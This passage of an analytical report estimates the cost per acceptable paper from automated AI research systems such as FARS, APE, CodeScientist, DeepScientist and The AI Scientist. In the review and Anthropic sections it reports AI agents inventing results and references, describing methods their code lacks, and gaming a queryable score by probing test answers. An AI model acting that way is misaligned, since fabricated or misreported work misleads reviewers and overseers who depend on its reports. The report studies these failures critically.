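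One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's acceptance threshold and put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored below the threshold. The team had decided in advance to withdraw all three, so the workshop never formally accepted the top-scoring paper, though the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it.

One success in three attempts is weak evidence of the quality of the system's papers. At the workshop's 70% acceptance rate, at least one of three average submissions would get in 97% of the time. If each paper had only a one-in-five chance, at least one would still get in almost half the time. The team had also hand-picked the three papers for their fit with the workshop's topic, their working code and their correct formatting.

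Researchers on the team also reviewed the three papers. They agreed that one was good enough for a workshop but concluded that none was good enough for the main ICLR conference. They say the system's common failings include underdeveloped ideas, code that doesn't correctly implement the main idea, a lack of rigour and inaccurate citations. The trial therefore doesn't show how much it would cost to generate a paper good enough for the main conference.

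### 282 human reviews of FARS papers

Tang and colleagues collected far more human reviews. In March and April 2026, 55 volunteers wrote 282 valid reviews of 140 of the 166 FARS papers. Analemma had selected 88 reviewers from 583 applicants based on their fit with the papers' topics, their academic standing and their reviewing experience. Most were PhD students, but 72 of the 88 had reviewed more than 20 papers.

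The volunteers used the ICLR 2026 scale, on which 6 is the acceptance threshold. Under rules adapted to FARS's format, short papers lost no marks for their length, and a rigorous test of a hypothesis that turned out to be false counted as a full contribution. Reviewers also had to check each paper's claims against its code, logs and raw results.

| Rating | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 8.2% |
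| 2 | 121 | 42.9% |
| 4 | 88 | 31.2% |
| 6 | 50 | 17.7% |
| 8 or 10 | 0 | 0% |

The average rating was 3.17. Reviewers also scored each paper out of 4 on three qualities, giving averages of 2.46 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution. Contribution correlated most strongly with the overall rating, at 0.74 compared with 0.45 for presentation, so better writing would probably do little to raise these papers' ratings.

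Tang and colleagues had a language model sort the reviewers' written comments into categories. Criticism of the experiments appeared in 93% of the reviews, including all 50 that gave a 6. Reviewers usually complained that the tests covered too few datasets or that the results might not hold in other settings. Some of this is due to the short format, but reviewers often found the evidence too thin even for a short paper with a single claim. They praised novelty in 54% of the reviews that gave a 6, but in only 22% of those that gave a 0 or a 2.

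The checks against code and logs revealed more serious problems. Reviewers recorded an integrity violation in 47 reviews, affecting 39 papers, or 28% of those reviewed. The violations included invented results, references that don't exist and descriptions of methods that the code didn't contain. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* reports similar faults in its ResearchArena audit. Most of the violations were in weak papers. A violation was recorded in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a 0, compared with one of the 50 that gave a 6.

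### What a passing FARS paper costs

FARS's papers cost about $1,120 each on average, so the 140 reviewed papers cost roughly $157,000 in total. The cost per passing paper depends heavily on how the reviews are combined.

| Bar | Papers that meet it | Cost per passing paper |
|---|---|---|
| Finished and reviewed | 140 of 140 | $1,120 |
| At least one rating of 4 or more | 97 of 140 | $1,600 |
| Average rating of 4 or more | 55 of 140 | $2,900 |
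| Every rating 4 or more | 44 of 140 | $3,600 |
| Average rating of 6 | 16 of 140 | $9,800 |
| Average rating of 6, from at least two reviewers | 2 of 95 | $53,000 |

The last two rows apply the same threshold, but the final row leaves out papers with only one reviewer. Those papers account for 14 of the 16 passes. Because nobody gave an 8 or a 10, a paper could average 6 only if every reviewer gave it a 6, which is much easier with one reviewer than with three.

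Even the two remaining passes may be partly due to luck. The 95 papers with several reviews received 237 ratings, of which 36 were 6s. If those 6s had been distributed at random, about one paper would have received only 6s. But unanimity is a stricter test than most conferences apply. Tang and colleagues present three papers as representative of FARS's output, each with ratings of 6, 6 and 4, and an area chair might accept a paper with those ratings. A realistic price for a paper that clears this rubric is therefore between $9,800 and $53,000, and the reviews don't support a much narrower range.

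The review process has other weaknesses, some of which Tang and colleagues point out. The volunteers weren't an independent conference committee, and they chose which papers to review. The named reviewers include two of the FARS paper's six authors. Reviewers reported using a language model for 74.5% of the reviews, mostly to polish the text or summarise. The allowances for short papers also make the standard lower than a conference's.

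Reviewers disagreed about as much as is normal for the field. Among papers with at least two reviews, 28% received identical ratings and another 47% received ratings one step apart. Roughly a quarter had a gap of two or three steps.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer gave 165 FARS papers an average score of 5.00, much higher than the human reviewers' per-paper average of 3.23. Yet it gave only 1.8% of them a score of 6 or more, compared with 11.4% for the human reviewers, because its scores cluster in the middle of the scale. The tool does distinguish between systems that differ greatly in quality, giving an average of 2.29 to 71 papers that The AI Scientist wrote with Claude Sonnet 3.5.

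### 936 agents and 202 human preprints

FARS's reviewers saw only AI-written papers, so their ratings have no human baseline. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the preprint platform alphaXiv, compared agents' papers with human-written ones. Maier (2026) describes its methods and results in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

For twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat system. They wrote 936 studies, with code and data, and reviewed one another's work. People chose the research topics and provided hardware and budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the experiments trained or examined small open-weight language models. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. That is unusually candid, probably because a rule gave negative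 results the same credit as positive ones.

The researchers matched 202 of the studies with human-written preprints from the same months. Two of Google's Gemini models rated the full texts on a 10-point scale without seeing the authors' names.

| Quality | Agents' average minus humans' average |
|---|---|
| Claims in proportion to the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
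| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) opens by reporting that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans', but the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating earlier results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human preprints, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The comparison is therefore better evidence for that laboratory's process than for AI agents in general. Replications may also score well on these measures because they have a clear method to follow and little need for a new idea.

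Using AI judges adds further doubt. In the same project, the researchers gave 21 text-only AI judges a simple test with scrambled text, and all of them failed. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers, and automated evaluators agreed only weakly with them. The scientists weren't neutral judges either, since they preferred ideas that resembled their own and valued a high chance of being right over novelty.

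The agents' own journal shows that a cheap review can be worth little. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in API charges, or less than four cents each. In one test, referees who read only the text caught the problem in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions openly discussed the problem.

Running the code gave more useful results. An agent turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and tested them on the data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Agents were less reliable at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect, although a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real effect.

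The $52.65 is the only cost Maier gives. It covers neither the experiments nor the writing, so it can't be turned into a cost per study.

### Few new methods in continual learning

The gap in novelty looks much larger in continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. This was the agents' most popular subject. Ahmad, Schmidgall and their colleagues compared the 125 main agent studies on it with 166 papers that leading machine-learning and language conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026.

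Ninety percent of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with only 20% of the agent studies. A proposed solution beat the strongest existing method in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. The agents usually built a small test environment, found a problem in it and stopped there.

The human papers had passed conference review, which rejects many papers that offer nothing new, while the agent studies had passed no comparable filter. A fairer comparison would include rejected human papers and would probably show a smaller gap. Comparing against accepted papers is still right for anyone who wants to know the price of a conference-level paper. If a study only has to introduce something new to pass, the cost per passing study is five times the cost per finished study.

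In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether agents could come up with an improvement that worked as well as one from a recent human-written paper. The paper described a training technique in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes, and the agents used models that had never seen it. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's gain, even though the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

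That result doesn't necessarily conflict with ScientistTwo's success on published problems. Nam and colleagues gave their system an existing method to improve, while Epoch AI's agents had to match an advance they hadn't seen. Epoch AI's early results also cover just one target, so they can't show how often agents would fail on others.

### Economics papers from Zurich

Most evidence on automated papers comes from machine learning, where an agent can run its own experiments. The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) at the University of Zurich tests the approach in economics. Its agents estimate the effects of policies such as taxes and regulations from existing public data. The post *an end to end ai pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) says this is appealing because most policies around the world never receive a rigorous evaluation.

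*Project APE*, a methods summary, describes a pipeline built on Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The agent proposes a question, downloads data, writes the statistical code and drafts the paper. If the data aren't available, it is supposed to switch to another question instead of inventing data. Eleven other models help rank ideas, check the code and review drafts. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) say in *Verifying the Verifiers* that the project generated 1,000 papers between January and April 2026.

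Every paper enters a tournament against articles from leading economics journals. A small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, reads two papers without being told which is AI-generated and picks the better one. It judges each pair twice, once in each order, because language models can favour whichever text comes first. A paper that fails an integrity check receives extra losses.

Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, collected the tournament's results in April. The 41 human papers had an average Elo rating of 1743, and the 981 AI papers averaged 1263. Elo is a chess rating system in which players gain points by winning, and more for beating stronger opponents. On the standard Elo scale, a paper rated 1743 would beat one rated 1263 about 94% of the time. So an AI judge clearly preferred the human papers, even though text-only judges can be lenient towards AI-written work. However, versions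 of the human papers may have been in the judge's training data, which could have given it an unfair clue.

Zampa also asked whether the agents do better on well-trodden topics. A language model converted each abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar abstracts have similar lists. Zampa then compared each APE paper with about 1.67 million economics abstracts and found its 100 nearest neighbours:

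literature support = average of exp((similarity − 1) ÷ τ) over the 100 nearest abstracts

Similarity equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The setting τ controls how quickly a neighbour's influence falls as its similarity decreases. Papers in crowded areas score higher than papers on unusual topics.

Among AI papers, a score one standard deviation higher went with 45 more Elo points (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). Among human papers, the estimate was 11 points (−34 to 56). This suggests that agents depend more than people on having plenty of earlier work to follow. But there were only 41 human papers, and the difference between the two groups was statistically clear on only one of the tournament's two rating systems. The AI judge may also prefer familiar topics.

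Choosing popular topics would close little of the average 480-point gap between human and AI papers. The 45-point gain would raise a paper's chance of beating an equally rated one only from 50% to about 56%.

### Errors in the Zurich papers

*AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily (光明日报), quotes an unnamed researcher who had read nearly all of the roughly 200 APE papers then public. The researcher thought very few of the topics were worth pursuing, placed most of the papers at the level of a beginning graduate student and would have rejected them outright.

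Much of the criticism concerned a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the policy. A careful paper includes tests of whether the groups followed the same trend before the policy and whether the result holds under other reasonable analytical choices. The researcher said the AI papers often lacked these tests or included them only for show.

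Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes *The Economist* on an AI verifier's check of 1,000 APE papers. The verifier found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them. Some of the severe errors invalidated a paper's main result. For a rough human comparison, the magazine worked with Refine, a company that checks research, to examine 100 randomly chosen papers that the top five economics journals accepted in 2026. One in ten had at least one grave error.

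The two figures aren't directly comparable, as the magazine acknowledges. The checks used different tools, and the human papers had already passed review at the most selective journals in the field. The verifier can also be wrong. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott report that the best model found 99% of the errors in a test where each paper contained one, but that verifiers miss more when a paper contains several. So the true number of faulty APE papers could be higher than 842, or lower if some reported errors were false alarms.

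Human papers are not a perfect standard either. Cowen also quotes the magazine's account of a study in which AI tried to reproduce the results of 48 social-science papers from their data and a description of their methods. When the results differed, the error was in the human paper about as often as in the AI's work, and more often when the AI model was better.

The Zurich team doesn't appear to have published a cost per paper. Only 158 of the 1,000 papers had no severe error, so a paper without one costs about 6.3 times as much as a finished paper. At ResearchArena's average of $9 per paper, that would be $57. APE's papers would probably cost more than that because of the extra reviews, and a paper without severe errors may still not be worth publishing. A catalogue entry, also called *Project APE*, notes the project's warning that people shouldn't use the papers to make policy.

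Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott estimate that the lowest price for a verifier that finds half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. Cheaper checking makes it more practical to discard bad papers, but it doesn't make the remaining ones more original. *The Economist* also mentions a comparison of APE papers with published work, which found that they differ mostly in their ideas.

### Papers and proofs with human guidance

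AI can contribute to stronger work when experts guide it. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a paper that reviewers accepted for a main-conference talk at ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. Researchers used an AI system to extend a method for training neural networks without the standard algorithm. They then verified the work thoroughly and edited the manuscript, so the paper's full cost includes their time. They describe the system as a tool and take responsibility for the paper.

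The human-guided mathematical proofs of late 2026 are far better than anything these pipelines have produced. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and a computer has checked every step. An API bill alone wouldn't give the cost of such a proof, because it would leave out Alpöge's work. It would also leave out the work of the mathematicians who are now trying to turn the machine-checked proof of a generalized version into one that people can understand (Torres, 2026, *No. 036*).

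## Adding failed runs, selection and human labour

An API bill leaves out people's time, whether the result is a famous proof or a workshop paper. To include it in the cost per passing paper, split total spending into two parts:

cost per passing paper = (machine spending + human hours × hourly wage) ÷ (papers produced × share that pass)

Machine spending covers tokens and processor time, including what failed runs used. Human labour is the time people spend preparing the system, choosing between its outputs and checking them.

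### Machine spending alone

The simplest case assumes no human labour. ResearchArena's papers cost about $9 each, and 8 of Claude Code's 39 papers (21%) passed, meaning they scored 6 or more with the Stanford reviewer. Dividing $9 by that share gives about $44 per passing paper.

This combines the average price for three agents with the pass rate of the best one. Claude Code had the longest runs, so its papers may have cost more than $9. If it had used the entire $1,000 budget, each passing paper would have cost $125. Pooling the three agents gives the $83 calculated earlier.

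None of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference when people inspected them, so the formula would divide by zero. It can still give a minimum cost. If the true pass rate were 2.6%, the chance that all 117 papers would fail would be (1 − 0.026)¹¹⁷, or about 5%. So with 95% confidence, the pass rate is at most about 2.6%, and a passing paper costs at least $9 ÷ 0.026, or about $350. There is no maximum, because the true pass rate could be zero.

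The calculation treats the papers as 117 independent draws from one system, although three different agents wrote them. For Claude Code alone, 39 failures are compatible with a pass rate of up to 7.7%, which lowers the minimum to about $120 at the average price. The inspection also differed from a conference review. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, the Cornell team say they focused on whether results and references were genuine and left novelty to the automated reviewers.

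### Failed attempts and human selection

ResearchArena counted every paper. Other teams make many attempts and keep a few, so the run that produced the final paper is only part of the cost. For the ICLR workshop trial, Yamada and colleagues generated 161 ideas and chose three. They then made 30 attempts at the experiments and 37 write-ups, choosing by hand which to keep at each stage, and submitted three papers. One scored above the workshop's threshold.

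At the prices reported second-hand, $15 to $20 for a set of experiments and $5 for a write-up, this work would cost $635 to $785. That is the API cost of one passing paper, excluding idea generation. A single set of experiments and one write-up would cost $20 to $25. Choosing ideas by hand avoided a much larger expense. If all 161 ideas had received ten attempts each, the average for the chosen three, the experiments would have cost $24,000 to $32,000. The cost per passing paper would have risen less steeply than this total if some of the other ideas had also led to passing papers.

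The price also depends on how thoroughly people check the results. *CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines ideas from recent papers with a library of ready-made code, then runs experiments on AI agents in simulated environments. It generated about 2,000 ideas. An expert picked 50 that looked workable and distinct, and commented briefly on each. The same plan can lead to different code each time, so the system tried each of the 50 ideas five times. The 250 runs cost an average of $4.23 each, or about $1,060 in total.

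Only 41% of the runs finished successfully. Most of the others hit a limit on time or on rounds of debugging. The system flagged 19 results as possible discoveries. Three outside researchers read the reports, and a majority judged 13 of the results sound and at least slightly new. One author then read the code and repeated the experiments with more data, which eliminated seven of those 13.

| Stage | Number | Cost each |
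|---|---|---|
| Completed run | About 103 | $10 |
| Result flagged by the system | 19 | $56 |
| Result passed by outside reviewers | 13 | $81 |
| Result confirmed by code review and replication | 6 | $176 |

In three of the seven late rejections, the effect disappeared with more data. In another, according to the report, an agent did better because it built and checked a graph of its surroundings. The code built the graph, but the agent never used it and picked its actions at random. Jansen and colleagues describe the six surviving discoveries as incremental, so $176 isn't the price of a conference paper. That figure also excludes the cost of generating the ideas.

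Jansen and colleagues also ran an early pilot on 100 ideas with no human input. Two results passed their internal review, a success rate of 2%, compared with 12% for the ideas the expert had chosen. With five runs per idea, each success would cost about $1,060 instead of $176. Over six discoveries, the expert's help would save about $5,300, enough to pay for 106 hours at $50 an hour. The pilot used an earlier version of the system and the counts are tiny, so the true saving could be very different.

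*DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) searched on a much larger scale. Its system starts from a published method and tries to beat it, using a language model to score new ideas and then testing the most promising ones. Across three problems, including detecting AI-written text, it generated about 5,000 ideas, tested about 1,100 and found 21 improvements, at a total cost of about $100,000.

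Their unit costs account for about $50,000 of that, or roughly half. Each idea cost $5, each test cost $20 in API charges, and each success cost another $150 to analyse and write up. The rest would pay for the project's 20,000 GPU-hours if rented at $2.50 each, a plausible price, but Weng and colleagues don't break down the total.

Each improvement therefore cost about $4,800. The system wrote five papers at $20,000 each, and an automated reviewer accepted three of them, or about $33,000 per acceptance. Three human experts scored the papers on the ICLR scale. The average was 5.0, close to the average for all ICLR 2025 submissions. The best two papers averaged 5.67, below the borderline-accept score of 6, so the cost of a paper at that level is unknown.

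Much of the money went on tests that never properly tested the idea. Experts examined 300 failed tests and found that about 60% had ended early because of errors in the code. If the same share applies to all the failures, about 650 ideas went untested. If the code had always worked and those ideas had succeeded as often as the properly tested ones, the search would have found about 51 improvements at roughly $2,000 each. Better coding models could therefore more than halve the cost of a success, even if their ideas were no better.

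The failures had some value, because the system stores every result and uses it to choose later ideas. In a one-week trial, it found one improvement with four GPUs and eleven with sixteen. GPU time per improvement fell from 672 hours to 244, possibly because the parallel searches shared results. The improvement counts are small and come from a single trial.

Few university laboratories could pay for a search like this. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a more modest one, in which the team generated about ten ideas and looked for one that worked. People rejected some of the ideas, and others failed to beat the existing method.

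### Adding people's time

None of these dollar totals includes wages. The best record of human hours comes from an independent test of the 2024 version of The AI Scientist. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) used it to study how to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, such as those that suggest films. They wrote a template for a simple recommendation algorithm, supplied two seed ideas and ran the system with GPT-4o. The system generated ten more ideas.

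Five of the twelve experiments failed because the system couldn't fix its own coding errors. The other seven became manuscripts. The API bill was $42, or $6 per manuscript, excluding electricity and the university's computers.

People spent about 25 hours on the project, or roughly 3.5 hours per manuscript. The template took 15 hours, and the other 10 went on seed ideas, reviewing outputs and refining results. The 25 hours exclude another five spent installing the software. An undergraduate did most of the work, but Beel and colleagues don't give a wage, so the table shows three.

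| Hourly wage | Labour, all seven manuscripts | API and labour, per manuscript | Labour's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $500 | $77 | 92% |
| $50 | $1,250 | $185 | 97% |
| $100 | $2,500 | $363 | 98% |

Labour would cost more than the API at any wage above $1.68 an hour. At $50 an hour, the template adds $107 per manuscript when its cost is spread over seven manuscripts, but would add only $7.50 if it were reused for 100. Even then, if the other work still took about 1.4 hours per manuscript, labour would cost $79 each, 13 times the API bill.

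Excluding manuscripts with errors raises the cost per paper further. Four of the seven manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers. In one experiment, the system was supposed to compare four settings but used the same one throughout. With human labour at $50 an hour, each of the three manuscripts without such errors cost about $430, compared with $14 for the API alone.

The AI Scientist's own reviewer rejected all seven papers. Seven failures are compatible with a pass rate as high as 35%, so a passing paper would cost at least $530 with labour or $17 without it. Current models would probably crash less often than GPT-4o, but that would save only part of the $42, so they would also have to save people's time to reduce the total much.

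Human labour adds proportionally less to the total when the machine bill is large. Three experts supervised DeepScientist and checked its results by hand. Weng and colleagues don't say how long this took, but even a month of full-time work by all three, about 480 hours, would cost $24,000 at $50 an hour, or about a quarter of the machine bill.

### Who pays for checking

People who build these systems often check the papers themselves and leave that work out of the reported cost. Two members of the Cornell team inspected every ResearchArena paper along with its code and results. They don't report their hours, but the experts who reviewed DeepScientist's papers took an average of 55 minutes each. At that pace, two people would need a combined 215 hours or so for 117 papers, worth about $10,700 at $50 an hour. That is almost 11 times what the papers cost to generate. Checking the code as well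 would probably take longer.

FARS relied on volunteers for its 282 reviews, which at 55 minutes each would take about 259 hours and be worth $12,900. That is a lot compared with the cost of a cheap pipeline, but only 8% of the $157,000 that Analemma spent on the reviewed papers. Tang and colleagues also required a person to review any paper before its release outside the project.

Submitting AI-generated papers to a conference takes up unpaid reviewers' time. If 2.6% of papers passed, the highest rate that the ResearchArena result allows, one acceptance would take about 39 submissions. Those submissions would cost the submitter $350 and, with three reviewers per paper and 55 minutes per review, use 107 hours of reviewers' time, worth about $5,400.

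Peer review is already a large hidden expense. Zeng and colleagues cite an estimate that reviewers spent more than 100 million hours on it in 2020, and that US reviewers' time was worth over $1.5 billion. Anyone who builds on the work also pays for errors that reviewers miss. They also cite an estimate that the US spends about $28 billion a year on preclinical research that others can't reproduce.

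Weng and colleagues withheld the part of DeepScientist that writes papers because they worried that people would use it to produce convincing but unverified papers. This limits the burden on others, but anyone with a general coding agent can now generate papers without that component.

### When automatic checks lower the cost

An automatic check can save money by rejecting bad papers before a person reads them. It can also reject good ones, and then the money spent on making them is lost. With an automatic check first:

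cost per good paper = (generation + automatic check + share sent to a person × human check) ÷ (share that are good × share of good papers that the automatic check passes)

The table compares a $9 paper with one that costs $1,120, the FARS average. It assumes that 5% of papers are good, that an automatic check costs $1, and that a person paid $50 an hour can check a paper without mistakes in two hours. The manuscript-only reviewer has the same error rates as Sakana's reviewer on 2025 papers, so it passes 83% of good papers and 52% of bad ones. The more accurate check is hypothetical and passes 90% of good papers and 10% of bad ones.

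| Method | $9 to generate | $1,120 to generate |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks every paper | $2,180 | $24,400 |
| Manuscript-only reviewer, then a person | $1,530 | $28,300 |
| More accurate automatic check, then a person | $530 | $25,200 |
| Perfect automatic check, no person | $200 | $22,400 |

The more accurate check cuts the cost of the cheap papers by three quarters. Both imperfect checks raise the cost of the expensive papers, because losing a good paper costs more than the checks save in reading time.

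An expensive pipeline gains more from checks made before the experiments, such as DeepScientist's scoring of ideas. Weng and colleagues estimate that fully testing all 5,000 ideas would have taken over 100,000 GPU-hours instead of 20,000, a difference of about $200,000 at $2.50 an hour. Scoring also seems to have led to better choices. When the team tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each problem, almost none succeeded, compared with 1% to 3% of those the system selected.

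Some checks are easy to automate. DeepScientist reruns the main program whenever its coding agent reports that the work is done, because about half of the first attempts hadn't finished. Automatically repeating CodeScientist's experiments with more data would have caught three of the seven late rejections. The other four were harder to catch because someone had to notice that a comparison was too weak or that the code didn't do what the report described. Jansen and colleagues say the fault may lie in only a few lines of a long program, and they consider faster code review essential for running such systems on a larger scale.

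Automatic checks work best when a computer can decide whether the result is right, as it can with a formal proof. A benchmark score measures less of what makes a paper good. DeepScientist's methods beat the published scores, but the human reviewers said its papers had too few tests and lacked comparisons with related work.

Weng and colleagues recommend large-scale trial and error for problems where tests are quick, such as some parts of chip design, but consider it impractical for drug synthesis or training large AI models from scratch. About 2% of DeepScientist's tests succeeded, so at $20 each, the tests added about $1,050 to the cost of each success. If each test cost as much as replicating a cancer biology paper, about $52,600, they would add $2.75 million at the same success rate.

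## Converting cost per paper into cost per researcher-hour

The API bill for a weak manuscript can be as low as $6, while an average FARS paper cost $1,120. Whether either is good value depends on how long a person would need to produce equally good work. Dividing the cost by those hours gives an hourly cost to compare with wages. But the hours are usually estimated, and a bad estimate can distort the result more than any error in the bill.

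### Agent-hours and researcher-hours

The cost per agent-hour depends only on the machine bill and the running time:

cost per agent-hour = machine spending ÷ hours of agent running time

The cost per researcher-hour equivalent instead divides the cost of a paper by the human hours needed for one of equal quality. The same calculation works for tokens:

tokens per researcher-hour equivalent = tokens per paper ÷ human hours for a paper of equal quality

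Suppose a 15-hour run costs $30, which is $2 per agent-hour whatever the run produces. If a person would need 60 hours to write an equally good paper, the run costs 50 cents per human hour replaced. If the person would need only three hours, it costs $10 per human hour replaced. If the paper is useless, the run replaces no human work, so the cost per human hour replaced is undefined.

The cost of the paper should include the wages of anyone who supervises the run.

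### A weak manuscript from The AI Scientist

Beel and colleagues generated seven manuscripts with the 2024 system and estimated that an undergraduate would need at least 20 to 40 hours to produce a similar one, and an experienced researcher 10 to 20. They put the API cost at $6 to $15 per manuscript, which works out to between 15 cents ($6 ÷ 40) and $1.50 ($15 ÷ 10) per hour of equivalent human work.

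The next table adds the 3.5 hours of human work per manuscript to the $6 API bill.

| Supervisor's hourly wage | Cost per manuscript | Per hour, if a person needs 40 hours | Per hour, if a person needs 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | $6 | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| $20 | $77 | $1.90 | $7.70 |
| $50 | $185 | $4.60 | $18.50 |
| $100 | $363 | $9.10 | $36.30 |

With supervision included, each researcher-hour replaced costs 9% to 36% of the supervisor's hourly wage, plus at most 60 cents in API fees. Beel and colleagues express the same ratio as a speed-up of 3 to 11 times over a human researcher.

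The replaced hours aren't worth much, though. Beel and colleagues compare the manuscripts to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, and say an experienced researcher would be reluctant to produce anything similar. If we count only the three manuscripts without incorrect or invented numbers, and assume a person could write an error-free version just as quickly, the cost rises to between $11 and $43 per hour replaced at a $50 hourly wage.

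### A short paper from FARS

There is no record of how long people would take to write papers like those from FARS, so this calculation assumes 100 to 400 hours per paper. FARS spends $1,120 and 130 million tokens on each paper, so replacing one researcher-hour costs $2.80 to $11.20 and uses 0.33 to 1.3 million tokens.

An experiment with human researchers supports the lower end of that range. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) gave 43 language-processing researchers one idea each, written by either a person or a language model. The researchers wrote the code, ran the experiments and reported the results in a short paper of at least four pages. This took them 103 hours on average. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, each paper cost about $2,660 in pay, or $26 an hour. The organisers covered computing costs separately.

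The resulting papers were also fairly weak. On a 10-point scale, reviewers gave an average of 4.0 to papers that began with a human idea and 3.4 to those that began with an AI idea. FARS's average of 3.17 isn't directly comparable because it came from different reviewers using a different form, but both groups of reviewers placed the typical paper well below a conference's standard.

At 103 hours, a FARS paper costs $10.90 per hour, about 40% of the hourly rate Si and colleagues paid. FARS also finds its own ideas and reads the literature, and counting the extra time a person would need for this would lower the hourly figure. The human average excludes hours spent on unfinished projects, which are the human equivalent of failed runs. Of the 66 people who joined the study, 23 didn't finish, nearly all for personal reasons.

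At the average token prices estimated earlier, tokens make up only $0.06 to $1.50 of the cost per human hour replaced, so cheaper tokens alone would barely reduce it.

### How the hourly price changes with quality

By the earlier estimate, a FARS paper with an average rating of 6 from human reviewers costs $9,800 to $53,000. A person would also need longer to write a paper that good, so the table includes a column for 1,000 hours.

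| FARS paper | 100 human hours | 400 human hours | 1,000 human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any finished paper, $1,120 | $11.20 | $2.80 | $1.10 |
| Average rating of 6, low estimate, $9,800 | $98 | $24.50 | $9.80 |
| Average rating of 6, high estimate, $53,000 | $530 | $132.50 | $53 |

A total of 1,000 hours is reasonable if it includes the time people spend on rejected papers. If each submission takes 320 hours and a conference accepts 32% of them, authors spend 1,000 hours per accepted paper. The true figure would be lower because authors often revise and resubmit a rejected paper instead of starting again.

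ResearchArena's papers cost $9 each. Dividing that by 400 hours gives about two cents per researcher-hour, but this assumes each paper is as good as one that takes a person ten working weeks, and none of them met the standard of a top conference.

ScientistTwo is better evidence that AI research can be cheap. Human reviewers rated a sample of its $3,765 papers equal overall to accepted human papers. If a person would need 400 hours per paper, that is about $9.40 per researcher-hour. However, ScientistTwo started with an existing method and working code. A person who started with the same might need far fewer than 400 hours, and at 100 hours the cost would be about $38 an hour.

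### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published an hourly cost for agents working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel for five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and API charges, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

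The agents' task was to train a strong model using labels from a much weaker one, a small-scale version of people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four existing methods, while the agents reached 0.97.

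Nobody knows how long people would take to reach 0.97, so the $22 isn't the cost of replacing a human hour. Anthropic has paid human researchers $150 an hour for similar work, and at that rate $18,000 would buy 120 hours, which is the break-even point. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they had already spent 112 hours to reach 0.23. So the agents were probably cheaper on this task, although the people were tuning known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones.

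The result was weaker outside the original test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues tested only one idea in this trial and suspect they adapted it poorly.

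Anthropic chose this problem because a computer can score every attempt. The agents had unlimited attempts, which let them exploit the scoring. Some tried many random starts and kept the one that scored highest. Others worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The team disqualified the hacks it detected, but a high score on a test that agents can query repeatedly is weaker evidence than a high score on new data. The $18,000 excludes the work of building the tests, which Wen and colleagues describe as substantial.

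### A closer comparison with human hours

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gives better evidence on how agent-hours compare with human hours. In the study, teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train small models out of ten bad behaviours, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). Each agent cost about $4 an hour in API charges, and every method also used about half an hour of training on an H200 processor. If we assume that an H200 costs $4 an hour and that each agent keeps one throughout, the total rises to about $8 per agent-hour.

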